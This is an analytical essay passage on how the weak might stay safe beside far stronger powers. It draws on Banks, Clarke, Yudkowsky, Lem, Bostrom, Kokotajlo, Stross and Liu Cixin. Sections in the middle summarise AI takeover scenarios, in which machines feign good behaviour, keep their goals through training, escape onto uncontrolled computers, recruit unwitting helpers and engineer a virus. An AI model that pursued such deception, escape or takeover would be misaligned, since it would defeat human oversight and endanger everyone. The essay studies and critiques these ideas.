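Critics have read stories like these as a fantasy of liberal imperialism. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, describes the Culture's philosophy as liberalism on the largest possible scale, and the international-relations scholar Chris Brown called the Culture a "liberal utopia" in the title of a 2001 article about its interventions. On this reading, Contact does what European empires claimed to do. It decides what counts as progress, judges other societies against its own, and overthrows governments that fall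 short.

Banks anticipated part of the charge. His essay explains that the Culture does not encourage immigration, because that would look like colonialism in disguise, and that Contact tries not to turn other peoples into small copies of the Culture or take away their most talented members. The Culture also takes no tribute and needs no land, which removes the main reason to doubt an empire's good intentions. It does benefit from Contact's good works, though, because its humans have everything they want and, in Banks's account, would find life a little empty without that work.

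A better defence is that choosing to leave people alone also has victims. In Banks's novella *The State of the Art*, a Contact ship visits Earth in 1977. Crew member Diziet Sma is appalled by what she sees and wants the Culture to intervene. The ship decides to leave Earth alone as a control, for comparison with planets where Contact does interfere. That choice respects human independence, but a person who starved to death on Earth in 1978 might reasonably have wanted the Culture to intervene.

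The critics' case is strongest against the secrecy. A caste system is hard to defend, and many lower-caste Chelgrians must have wanted help. But nobody told them about the plan or asked whether they would accept the risk of a civil war. Open help would have been slower and might have failed, but it would have let people who knew Chelgrian society point out the danger.

The Culture's members do not always agree about using force. When it went to war with the Idirans, a religious species bent on conquest, its ships and habitats voted separately, and the losing minority declared itself neutral. Much of this Peace faction never rejoined. An appendix to *Consider Phlebas* (1987), Banks's novel about the war, puts total casualties at 851.4 billion.

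### The outside context problem

The Minds are guardians to almost everybody they meet, but in *Excession* they meet something stronger. Banks invented the term "outside context problem" for this. His usual example is a tribe that dominates a fertile island, has subdued or befriended its neighbours, and has enough spare food to build temples. Then an iron ship with no sails steams into the bay, and men with guns tell the islanders that they are now subjects of an emperor. The tribe had prepared sensibly for every enemy it could imagine. According to Banks, most civilisations encounter only one such problem, because it ends them.

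In the novel, the ship in the bay is a perfectly black sphere that appears near the edge of Culture space. It seems to be older than the universe, and it resists every attempt to examine it. Some of the Minds then behave badly, and Banks compared them to barbarian kings who hear of gold in the hills. One group has already been manipulating the Affront, a species devoted to cruelty, into stealing a fleet of Culture warships, to give the Culture an excuse to go to war and end that cruelty. The Affront take the fleet towards the sphere. A giant ship called the *Sleeper Service* sends eighty thousand warships of its own, and the sphere responds with a wave of destructive energy.

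The wave stops only after the *Sleeper Service* transmits a complete copy of its mind into the sphere. The sphere then disappears. In the epilogue it turns out to be an intelligent being that helps travellers pass between universes. It has also been assessing the local civilisations and concludes that they are not ready to learn what lies beyond their universe.

For a few days, the Minds are in the position of the islanders. They cannot defeat the sphere or understand its aims, and they survive because it chooses to spare them. Every human in the Culture indirectly depends on the same decision. Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* quotes the critic David Pattie's remark that the main plot is "played out over their heads by the Minds". A people with excellent guardians can still lose everything if somebody stronger than the guardians arrives, and may not hear about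 it until afterwards.

### The Overlords

In Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), huge ships appear above the world's major cities. Their owners, the Overlords, rule through the United Nations and stay out of sight. They end war and poverty, and interfere directly only now and then, as when they make every spectator at a Spanish bullfight feel the bull's pain. One government fires a nuclear missile at the ship of Karellen, the Overlord in charge of Earth, and he ignores it. When the Overlords show themselves after fifty years, they look like devils, with horns, wings and tails, but most people are by then too comfortable to mind.

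Karellen forbids humans to explore space and does not say why he has come. Decades later, children begin to dream of distant worlds and move objects with their minds. Soon their parents can no longer recognise them as their own. The Overlords take them to a separate continent, and no more ordinary children are born. The adults die out, some by suicide. The children eventually join the Overmind, a vast group mind made up of many former species, and use up the Earth as they leave.

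The Overlords had come to supervise this change, which they did not cause. Karellen explains that human research into psychic powers might otherwise have produced a diseased mind able to infect other, greater minds. Clarke treats the change as a kind of growing up, and the children may gain more than anybody in the book can understand. It does not look like security for humanity, though, because the adults lose their children, who keep almost nothing that made them human.

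For a hundred years, even a careful observer could not have predicted the end of the story from the Overlords' behaviour. They really were gentle, and they prevented a great deal of suffering. A guardian who cares about the people it protects and a caretaker who is keeping them healthy for somebody else may act the same way until the last stage of the plan. Humans could have learned which of these the Overlords were only from the Overlords themselves, who had decided not to tell them.

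The Overlords are not free either, because they must serve the Overmind. They can never join it, because their species has reached an evolutionary dead end, and they study each people they tend in the hope of learning how to escape. Their good character therefore protects humans only as far as their orders allow.

### "Three Worlds Collide"

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for his work on the dangers of AI, wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) to illustrate some points about the nature of morality. It presents the problem of benevolent reformers especially clearly. A human starship investigates a nova and meets two alien species there, one weaker than humans and one much stronger. Ships in this universe travel by starlines, wormholes that open near stars.

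In *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, the first part of the novella, the weaker species, the Babyeaters, look like crystalline insects. Each parent may have a hundred children, who can think and talk, and the adults eat nearly all of them. The custom began as a way to share limited food. Parents who spared their own young were cheating the tribe, so the tribe punished them, and the species built its whole morality on the emotions that enforced the rule. Its word for "good" means "to eat children". The Babyeaters love their children, who scream as they die. The humans find that they could break any shield on the Babyeater ship and begin to discuss whether to use force to save the children.

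Then the Superhappies arrive. They are kind, honest and far more advanced than humans, and they find pain intolerable in others as well as in themselves. They too want to save the Babyeater children, and they notice that human children also suffer.

| Species | Strength | View of suffering | Change under the Superhappies' plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Weakest; their power source is about a tenth as strong as the humans' | The death of children is a holy sacrifice | They eat their young only before the young become conscious |
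| Humans | In the middle | Some pain belongs to a worthwhile life | They lose pain and embarrassment, and learn to eat young that are not conscious |
| Superhappies | Strongest by a wide margin | All pain is intolerable | They take on some human tastes, such as art and humour, and some Babyeater ones |

The Superhappies consider this a fair compromise, because every species changes, including their own. When the Babyeaters refuse, the Superhappies destroy their ship and prepare to change them anyway. The humans may negotiate over details, but they can see that the Superhappies would do the same to them if they refused.

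The story has two endings, which depend on whom the Confessor, the officer responsible for the crew's sanity, decides to stun. In the first, he stuns the pilot, so the captain's acceptance of the plan stands and humanity gives up pain. In the second, he stuns the captain, and the crew return to the human colony of Huygens and make its sun explode. The explosion kills fifteen billion people, including shiploads of children who do not get away in time, and cuts the only known link between the Superhappies and the rest of humanity. The starline network is so large that the Superhappies may never find humans again.

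Yudkowsky called the second ending the true one, but according to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, one of the most common reactions among readers is that the first ending is better. These readers do not think that becoming painless humans with a strange diet is terrible enough to justify killing fifteen billion people to prevent it.

The Superhappies' position is hard to answer because the humans have just used almost the same argument. They believed they could rightly stop the Babyeaters from eating children, since the children suffer horribly and have not agreed to it. Human children also suffer without having agreed to it. If a stronger species may step in to protect children from their own society, the Superhappies may step in on Earth.

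One reply is that the two cases differ in degree, because a child who dies screaming loses far more than a child who breaks an arm or has her heart broken at sixteen. This is reasonable, but it relies on a human scale of suffering, and the Superhappies use a different one. Another reply is that pain plays a part in courage, sympathy and much else that humans value, so removing it could damage things the Superhappies never intended to touch. Some readers suggested a compromise in which people would be free of pain by default and could switch it back on as adults. This would be better than the Superhappies' offer, because it would spare children pain they never consented to and still let adults choose.

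The Superhappies could know everything about human psychology and still think they should change it. Greater kindness would not protect the humans, since a kinder Superhappy would care even more about human pain. The humans could be safe from such a species only if it also believed that people have a right to stay as they are, even if it finds their way of life horrible. The Babyeaters could ask the humans for the same tolerance, and few readers would want the humans to grant it.

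In the second ending, the humans save themselves by limiting the Superhappies' reach, much as Pham does with the Countermeasure, and with similarly terrible consequences. Both endings assume that nobody can argue the Superhappies out of their plan.

### Golem XIV and the Sublimed

Stanisław Lem, the Polish novelist and philosopher, imagined a superintelligence with no plans for humans. His *Golem XIV*, published in part in 1973 and in full in 1981, takes the form of a set of documents about a computer that the American military builds to plan its wars. As the computer's intelligence grows, it loses interest in military strategy, which it finds logically incoherent, and gives lectures on evolution and the human mind instead. It pauses its own development for a time so that it can still communicate with its audience. Another machine, Honest Annie, is as far above Golem as Golem is above people.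 One day Golem stops speaking, and the remaining humans never learn why.

Lem said that Golem shares only one trait with humans, a cool and purely intellectual curiosity. Golem does not enjoy human company, and its curiosity leads it away from people, presumably because it has learned what it wanted to know about them. Banks's Minds are also curious, but they enjoy human company, and their curiosity keeps them among people for thousands of years. Curiosity alone is therefore poor protection for the weak, because it protects them only while they remain interesting.

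Banks's galaxy also has absentees, since whole civilisations can Sublime, leaving the ordinary universe for a form of existence that those who stay behind cannot understand. Banks wrote that an uncountable number of peoples had either done so or withdrawn into private retreats. The Sublimed hardly ever interfere with anyone, although they presumably could. In this picture, the most powerful beings in the galaxy are the least dangerous because it no longer contains anything they want.

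If every civilisation eventually loses interest in the ordinary world, only those that have not yet done so can threaten the weak. The Culture has long had the means to Sublime but prefers to stay, and the Affront enjoy their present lives too much to leave. Departure can also cause trouble for the neighbours. In *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), less advanced species gather around the Gzilt, who are about to Sublime, hoping to take over what they leave behind. A small civilisation that had lived safely beside the Gzilt for thousands of years might then face the same weapons in the hands of a more dangerous species.

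One exception to the rule of absence is in *Look to Windward*, where a small part of the Chelgrian people has Sublimed but stays in touch with the rest. It has built a real heaven for dead Chelgrians, modelled on their religion. After the civil war, the Sublimed Chelgrians tell the living that they will uphold a religious rule under which the war dead may not enter until somebody has avenged them, life for life. This sends Quilan on a mission that nearly kills billions of people in the Culture, which had no quarrel with the Sublimed.

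### The kind master

Many philosophers would say that people in a guardian's care lack something important even if the guardian is reliably kind, makes few mistakes and never becomes bored. In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a person is free only if nobody can interfere in their choices at will. A slave whose master is gentle and leaves him alone is still unfree, because he lives as he likes only with the master's permission. Pettit called this condition "domination" and its absence "freedom as non-domination".

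By this standard, the Culture's humans are not free, however pleasant their lives. Anyone, human or machine, may propose a referendum on any issue, and everyone it affects may vote, but a Mind or another machine usually carries out the result. Banks joked that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour. Some characters suspect that the Minds also steer the votes. Humans could not easily find out, because any inquiry would have to rely on information and machines that the Minds run.

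One possible reply to the objection is that non-domination is impossible when the capability gap is large and cannot be closed. The strong will be able to interfere whether they are kind or cruel, so a weak people can hope only for a good master. That seems right for people who already live beside a superintelligence, but the objection is still a reason to hesitate for people deciding whether to build one or move closer to one.

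Pettit thought a government could tax and arrest people without dominating them if they could effectively control what it did, through elections, courts and the threat of protest. The humans who live under the Minds have no comparable control. Other Minds could stop one that turned cruel, and probably would, but they would be acting on their own rules. Norms among the strong may make the weak much safer without giving them any control.

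Dependence on guardians also carries a risk that accumulates over time. Suppose, for illustration, that the guardians have a one in a thousand chance of turning against their wards in any given century. The chance that they would have done so at least once in the Culture's nine thousand years is about 9 per cent. Over a hundred thousand years it is about 63 per cent. The cumulative risk stays low indefinitely only if the chance per century keeps falling, for example because each generation of Minds gets better at designing the next. Banks's steady, self-correcting Culture might achieve that, but its humans would have to rely on the Minds to tell them so.

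Banks wrote that people who dislike the Culture may leave and join any civilisation that suits them better, but they lose access to the Culture's technology. Contact supervises their arrival so that they do not start with too great an advantage over their new neighbours, and it may interfere again later if it sees fit.

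## No safety for the weak: intelligence as total dominance

Banks's Minds are overwhelmingly powerful and fond of people. Several philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence think a superintelligence could be that powerful, but they see no reason to count on it being fond of us. In their view, a large enough lead in intelligence becomes a lead in everything else, including weapons, money, science and persuasion, and the weaker side then survives only if the stronger side allows it. Distance, numbers and strong walls would offer little protection, because a superintelligence would be far better than humans at getting round such obstacles.

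The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom warned early on, in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006), that a superintelligence might become "unstoppably powerful" by out-thinking everybody else and inventing new technology. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the warning into an argument with several steps.

### From a clever machine to a singleton

Bostrom compared humans with other apes. Human brains are only somewhat larger and more complex, yet humans build cities and decide which forests are left for chimpanzees. He inferred that a fairly small difference in general mental ability can produce an enormous difference in power, and that a machine well above the human level might have a similar advantage over humans.

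*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, lists the six "cognitive superpowers" he thought would matter most in a struggle for control: improving one's own intelligence, planning against opposition, manipulating people, breaking into computers, inventing technology and earning money. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. A machine need not start with all six, because one that is very good at AI research could give itself the others.

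Bostrom describes a machine takeover in four phases. Researchers build a machine that increasingly helps to improve itself. At some point it does most of this work, and its intelligence explodes as Good described. It then prepares in secret, making a long-term plan, behaving well and escaping its makers' control if necessary. Once humans no longer threaten it, it acts openly, and may begin by killing them so that nobody can interfere.

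A machine in the last phase has what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his definition of this as a lead in technology and other respects big enough to give its owner "complete world domination". If the machine uses the advantage, the result is a singleton, a world order with one effective decision-maker at the highest level. A singleton can rule well or badly, and a democratic world government would also be one.

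A power with a decisive advantage might choose not to use it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. Bostrom considered this case and thought an AI might show less restraint. A government has voters, rival departments and soldiers who may refuse orders, and it may not want to risk everything on a war. A machine whose copies all share one aim would face no internal opposition, and it might accept any gamble with good enough odds.

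He also thought that keeping control would be easier than gaining it. A patient singleton with no opponents that was careful about risks to its survival could spread through much of the reachable universe with abilities no greater than present-day humanity's. He estimated that the matter and energy there could support at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations, enough to simulate 10⁵⁸ human lives.

Much of the argument's force comes from its definition of a superpower. An agent that can out-plan, out-argue and out-invent everyone else combined will win almost any contest, and few critics would deny this. Critics doubt that one agent could get so far ahead without someone catching up or stopping it first.

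### Sable

The latest full statement of the view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everybody on Earth will die. Engineers do not write the aims of a modern AI line by line. They train it until it performs well, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the aims that come out of this process to be strange ones. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, and humans are sitting on some of both. (Whether a dominant machine might still have a reason to spare them is a separate question.)

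The middle part of the book tells a story about how it could happen. A company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable and runs it overnight on two hundred thousand chips to see whether it can solve famous mathematical problems. Sable uses part of the night to plan how to keep its own aims through the next round of training. Once customers are renting Sable, its copies work together to get it onto computers that Galvanic does not control. There it collects money and human helpers, many of whom do not know who they are working for.

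Eventually Sable has a laboratory make a virus that seems mild at first but later gives people cancer. The survivors need AI to design treatments and robots to do the work of the dead, so machines run more and more of the economy. For most of the story, Sable is not vastly more intelligent than its makers. It hesitates to repeat their mistake by building a cleverer successor that might not share its aims. When it solves that problem, it becomes a true superintelligence, and the remaining humans die as its factories take over the planet.

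Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer this as a forecast, and they expect a real superintelligence to do something nobody has thought of. They compare the situation to a beginner playing against a chess program. He can safely predict that he will lose, but not which moves will beat him.

The comparison is fair up to a point, since a critic who rules out one step of the Sable story has not ruled out every other route. But chess players start with the same pieces. A perfect player with only a king cannot beat a beginner who has a king and a queen, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. A newly built machine has no army or factory, so its starting position might be just as hopeless. However, Sable gets most of its resources by talking people into handing them over, which the rules of chess do not allow.

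### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky had already written a story about a superintelligence that starts with almost no resources. In *That Alien Message* (2008), the superintelligence is humanity. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, timed so that people on Earth see one star change every second. The changes stop after a month and a half, having delivered about four million bits that seem to form a kind of picture. The next picture comes ten years later. Between pictures, scientists work out what physics the objects in them must obey, and by the fifth picture they can roughly predict what it will show.

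Thousands of years later, the pictures show creatures with tentacles trying to teach humans the word "rock". Humans realise that their universe is a simulation run by beings who are slow and not very bright. They decide to escape and, until then, to avoid suspicion by pretending to be stupid.

A million years pass before the aliens explain how to reply. Humans then need about thirty minutes of alien time to learn alien psychology and persuade the aliens to give them internet access, and five more to work out the network. They break into servers, read the aliens' physics papers and solve the local equivalent of protein folding. Then they use stolen electronic money to pay an unsuspecting alien to mix the contents of some vials that have arrived by post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better ones. The escape takes three alien days, or half a billion human years.

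The aliens start with nearly every advantage. They own the computer that runs the humans' universe and could switch it off, while the humans own nothing in the aliens' world. But the humans have time to gain knowledge, which they use to obtain money, helpers and finally machines. The story makes the same point as Vinge's example of a prisoner with slow-thinking jailers but goes much further, because these prisoners gain the means to overpower their jailers.

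Yudkowsky's own moral was about how efficiently minds use evidence. He claimed that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently, and that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. But considering a hypothesis is much easier than knowing that it is true. The humans in the story also don't reach the aliens' technology by thought alone. They rely on a handful of the aliens' physics papers, from which they learn far more than the aliens had.

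The escape also depends on technology the aliens already have. They have an internet, a postal service, and laboratories that make molecules to order without checking what they are for. If the medieval Tines had been running the simulation, the same humans would have found nothing to hack and nobody to make the molecules. The humans also carry on their plan for half a billion years without anyone revealing it, which no real human society has come close to doing.

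### Elephants and mice

The computer scientist Ernest Davis made the best-known objection to inferring power from intelligence. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Davis (2014) agreed that a general AI could be dangerous but denied that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the small increase in brain size and complexity that separates humans from other apes. Davis replied that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no comparable effect. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but does not dominate mice. A superintelligence might be as far above humans as the elephant is above the mouse and gain just as little power from it.

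Readers of *Superintelligence* disagreed about why humans are the exception. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant argued that people who lived 20,000 years ago were closer in ability to chimpanzees than to a modern human with the internet, although their brains were much like modern ones. Another pointed out that Stone Age humans had already spread over the whole planet, which chimpanzees never did.

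Both remarks fit the idea of a threshold. Once a species can store what it learns and teach it to its children, its power can grow for thousands of years while its intelligence stays the same. On this account, Davis is right that intelligence and power do not rise in step. That is little comfort, though, because a machine could read the culture that already exists instead of taking thousands of years to build its own.

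Davis also doubted that speed would matter much, arguing that the only effect of running faster is "to save you time". A slower machine could do anything that one ten times as fast could do, by taking ten times as long. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a February 2015 post, answered that saving time is what makes a fast machine dangerous. Bostrom had argued that physics allows a machine to run at least a million times faster than a human brain. At that speed, AI scientists could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour and about 2,700 years in a day.

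MIRI is clearly right that speed of thought matters in a contest, since a general who needs ten years to think of the winning move will lose the war. (Even a millionfold advantage is small compared with the one in "That Alien Message", where humans think about sixty billion times faster than the aliens. A millionfold advantage would give those humans about 8,000 years in three alien days.) But equating an hour with 115 years of progress assumes that progress consists entirely of thinking, and thinking faster doesn't make cells divide or concrete set any sooner.

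Suppose a tenth of a research project's time goes on experiments that nobody can speed up. Even if the thinking takes no time, the project finishes only ten times sooner, not a million times. A cleverer researcher could reduce the time spent on experiments by choosing better ones or running many at once. MIRI accepted the general point and gave the example of a discovery that requires a huge particle accelerator, which would make it easier for humans to monitor an AI. Speed is therefore most dangerous in work that involves little except thinking, computers and conversation, which includes most of the covert part of the takeover Bostrom describes.

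Davis thought Bostrom's machine was far too close to omnipotent, and could not see how it would outwit the united efforts of eight billion people. MIRI replied that it would not need omnipotence, because humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being all-powerful. Davis's objection also depends heavily on people uniting, which humans facing a stronger enemy have often failed to do.

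### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In a 2020 piece for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo used three historical cases from a single generation to argue that a small force with a modest lead can conquer a much larger one.

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and two years later he had taken Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, a city of more than 200,000 people.
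- Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him for months.
- Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal from 1506, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, against states with plenty of gunpowder of their own.

None of these conquerors had anything like godlike technology. Kokotajlo guessed that, besides good weapons, they had strategic and diplomatic cunning gained from experience. The Spanish had practised on the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been building forts along the African coast for about a century. But they knew little about the places they attacked, and they quarrelled constantly among themselves. Cortés even had to defeat a Spanish army sent to arrest him. If they could conquer with such limited advantages, Kokotajlo argued, an AI could take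 over without miraculous inventions, perhaps by advising one human faction against another.

Historians tell the Mexican story differently. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Restall argued that black and native fighters on the Spanish side vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, and that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary role. According to a review on the Native American news site ICT, he rejected the idea that the Aztecs fell to superior cunning. They were accomplished diplomats, and they fell because of disease, political rivalry in the Valley of Mexico and Spanish steel.

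By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops at the final assault and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so Spaniards made up roughly one per cent of the army. The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), by the archaeologist David Carballo, explains that states in the region usually dominated and taxed their neighbours but did not try to run their religion or politics, so the Tlaxcaltecs had no reason to expect the direct rule that Spain later imposed. They misjudged the Spaniards badly, but they won recognition as a semi-autonomous "Indian Republic" for the rest of the sixteenth century.

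The role of disease is harder to settle. Macmillan's *The Fall of the Aztecs*, from a history textbook, describes a smallpox epidemic in 1520 that killed the new Aztec ruler within months of his taking power. When readers raised the issue of disease, Kokotajlo replied that the epidemic also struck Cortés's allies, arrived after the Spaniards had fled the city, and had nothing to do with Albuquerque's victories. Disease may have weakened the empires by more than the number of soldiers it killed. An army that outnumbers its enemy ten thousand to one would still outnumber it a thousand to one after losing nine-tenths of its men, but an empire that has just lost most of its people, its ruler and his heir may be unable to field the remaining tenth. The Inca empire also had a civil war.

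Kokotajlo also claimed that the conquerors had few failures to set against their successes, which was too generous. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico alive. The Mapuche of Chile killed their would-be conqueror, Pedro de Valdivia, in 1553 and stayed independent for another three centuries. They had no single capital or emperor for the Spaniards to capture, which may have helped them more than any weapon. Even Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea open to his rivals.

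The conquests show that counting soldiers is a poor way to predict who will win, but they are weaker evidence about intelligence, because the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. They also fit badly with the claim that numbers and allies do not matter, since Cortés won by acquiring both. An intelligent machine might be very good at doing the same, but its success would then depend on whether it could find allies, as Cortés did in Tlaxcala.

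### What a head start is worth

Unlike an invader from across the sea, which arrives already ahead, an agent that develops among rivals has to build its lead before they catch up, so the length of its head start matters.

If capability doubles every T months, the leader's capability after t months is proportional to 2^(t/T). A follower L months behind has the capability the leader had L months ago, which is proportional to 2^((t − L)/T). The leader is therefore 2^(L/T) times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every four months and the follower is twelve months behind, the leader is 2³, or 8, times as capable.

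| Doubling time | 3 months behind | 12 months behind | 36 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 4 months | 1.7 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 512 to 1 |
| 1 month | 8 to 1 | 4,096 to 1 | about 69 billion to 1 |

The formula no longer contains the time t, so the ratio stays the same as long as both sides keep doubling at the same pace. A leader who is eight times ahead today will still be eight times ahead in ten years. The ratio depends only on how much the leader has grown in the last L months, so it rises only if growth speeds up, and it falls back towards one if growth slows near some physical limit.

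A civilisation that is not growing at all is much worse off. If its ability stays fixed while a machine's doubles every four months, a machine that starts out equal to it will be eight times as capable after one year, 64 times after two and 512 times after three. The constant ratio therefore protects a superintelligence's rivals, if it has any, much better than it protects ordinary humans. (Whether such rivals would protect anyone else is a question of its own.)

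A ratio of 8 to 1 also means little unless we know what is doubling. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes many measures of AI as doubling every few months. But a system that scores eight times as high on some measure does not necessarily have eight times the power, and if Davis is right, it may have hardly any more.

Forethought asked whether one country could outgrow all the others without attacking anybody. At present it could not, because economies grow roughly exponentially, and those that grow at equal rates stay about the same size relative to each other. But human-level AI might let a country turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output and so more workers. Growth would then accelerate, and a bigger economy would grow faster than a smaller one.

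For example, if each economy's yearly growth rate is 10 per cent times its size, an economy of size 1 starts by growing at 10 per cent a year and an economy of size 2 at 20 per cent.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 years | 10 | 1.7 | 6 to 1 |
| 4.9 years | 100 | 2 | 51 to 1 |

The leader's size would become infinite after five years, so no real economy could stay on this curve to the end. But a leader could stay on it long enough to leave the follower with a tiny share of the world.

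Trade changes the result because the United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output. If the other countries traded among themselves, they would form an economy three times its size and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country would need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks a leader in AI might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The leader would then have to limit its trade with everyone else, which would do it some harm because no country can make advanced chips entirely by itself.

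Copying is a more serious obstacle. A follower can buy a robot and take it apart, hire away staff or steal the designs. A leading country's companies would also want to sell their AI abroad. An American system might show German workers how to build better robots in German factories, leaving those robots in Germany. Forethought concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. An alliance against authoritarian states or a small group that had seized power might make such an effort. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one commenter thought this too cautious. The commenter argued that once AIs do all the secret research, no human employees are left to spy or leak, so even a small nation with a head start of years might outgrow the world if nobody attacked it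 or cut off its trade.

A single company would have a harder time. In Forethought's example, a company acquires $1 trillion worth of self-replicating machinery, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion worth of productive capital. If the machinery doubles every month, it is worth $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought doubted that machinery would double so quickly soon after the arrival of human-level AI. It guessed that each doubling would take about a year, so the same growth would take nine years. In a later note, Forethought says it is more plausible that the company would succeed if rapid improvement in software comes first.

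Any such lead could vanish once the leader reached the limits of technology and the others caught up. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy falls on Earth, and a country that used a temporary lead to claim the rest could stay ahead permanently without taking anything that anyone was using at the time.

### Losing without a war

In *Accelerando* (2005), the British novelist Charles Stross describes the losing side of this process through three generations of the Macx family. Manfred Macx does very well in the fast-changing economy of the early twenty-first century by giving his ideas away. By the time his grandson Sirhan is an adult, self-improving minds, descended in part from automated companies, are taking apart the inner planets to build computers around the sun.

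Humans call these minds the Vile Offspring. Their economic system, Economics 2.0, distributes resources better than any human market, but no ordinary human mind can follow it. People can join only by rebuilding their minds so thoroughly that little of the original person is left. Those who refuse can still trade with one another, but nothing they make is worth much to the Offspring. Many of these people live in floating cities in Saturn's atmosphere and argue about whether to leave in case the Offspring want Saturn too.

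Property stops protecting Stross's humans because it depended on courts and governments that the stronger side no longer needs. The humans never lose a battle, and no superintelligence has to deceive them as Sable deceives its makers. They could have been richer than any humans before them and still had no say in what happened to the planets.

Some of them eventually settle several light-years away, near a brown dwarf, a dim object too small to shine as a star. The great minds rarely travel, because distance slows communication between their parts, and so poor a place has little to attract them. The settlers are safe there for much the same reason as the creatures in Ravna's abyss, but they are not quite out of reach. Manfred's robot cat, Aineko, began as a toy and has become a superintelligence that has manipulated the family for generations, and it still visits them when it wants something.

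## No safety for anyone: the dark forest and the first strike

Poverty and distance protect Stross's settlers but would not protect anyone in Liu Cixin's universe. The characters in his novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) come to believe that any civilisation, however backward, may one day become dangerous, so a careful neighbour that locates it will destroy it. The neighbour is not safe either, because another civilisation may find it.

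### Two axioms and a hunter

The argument begins in the prologue of *The Dark Forest* (Liu, 2015). Ye Wenjie, a retired astrophysicist, meets Luo Ji, an unambitious sociology lecturer, at a grave and suggests that he should found a science of "cosmic sociology". She expects the relations between civilisations to be simple enough to study mathematically, because distance hides their internal complications, much as it reduces stars to points. She gives him two axioms: survival is the primary need of civilisation, and civilisation keeps growing while the total matter in the universe stays the same. She says he will also need two concepts, the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion, but leaves before explaining them.

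Luo Ji works out the chain of suspicion for himself. Zhang (2024) explains the idea in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*. One civilisation cannot tell whether another is benevolent or malicious. It also cannot tell whether the other thinks it is benevolent, or what the other thinks it thinks, and so on. Two peaceful peoples may therefore have good reason to fear each other. Luo Ji believes that people on Earth can usually break such a chain by talking, because they belong to one species and live close together. But a civilisation that sends a question to a star a hundred light-years away must wait two centuries for an answer.

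A technological explosion is a very sudden growth in a civilisation's abilities. Life on Earth is billions of years old, but humans developed modern technology in about three hundred years. An observer two hundred light-years away who looked at Earth in 2026 would see the Earth of 1826, which had steam engines but no radio. If he immediately fired a weapon that travelled at almost the speed of light, it would arrive in 2226. He would have to judge from what he saw of 1826 what humans could do four hundred years later.

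This makes the weak dangerous to the strong. Banks's Minds can watch a primitive people for centuries to see what it becomes, but Liu's civilisations think waiting is too dangerous, because a large capability gap might close in the time a message takes to arrive. In his earlier novel *The Three-Body Problem*, the Trisolarans, whose planet orbits three suns about four light-years from Earth, send a fleet to conquer it. The voyage takes more than four hundred years, and they calculate that humans will have overtaken them by then. So they first send sophons, supercomputers the size of subatomic particles, to spy on humans and ruin their physics experiments.

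Luo Ji concludes that a civilisation cannot safely talk to a neighbour, because of the chain of suspicion, and cannot safely ignore it, because of the technological explosion. He compares each civilisation to an armed hunter in a dark forest, who has to keep quiet and shoot at the first sign of anyone else.

Both of his concepts rely on something that the axioms do not guarantee. A younger civilisation can catch up only if it grows faster than the older one, for instance because the older has slowed down. An old civilisation might slow because it was close to the limits of technology, but in that case the younger one could draw level without getting far ahead. Liu could answer that drawing level is enough in a universe where one shot destroys a star. (Whether anyone could fire such a shot is a question for physics.)

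The chain of suspicion depends on minds being able to hide their thoughts, which Liu's Trisolarans cannot do. Their brains display what they think as electromagnetic waves, so they have no hidden intentions to suspect in one another. When a human ally tells them the story of a wolf that disguises itself as a grandmother, they cannot see why the wolf spoke to the children, because they assume the children would have known its plan at once. A civilisation that could prove its intentions to strangers could also break the chain, but Luo Ji does not think anyone can do this between the stars.

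### How a weak world holds off a strong one

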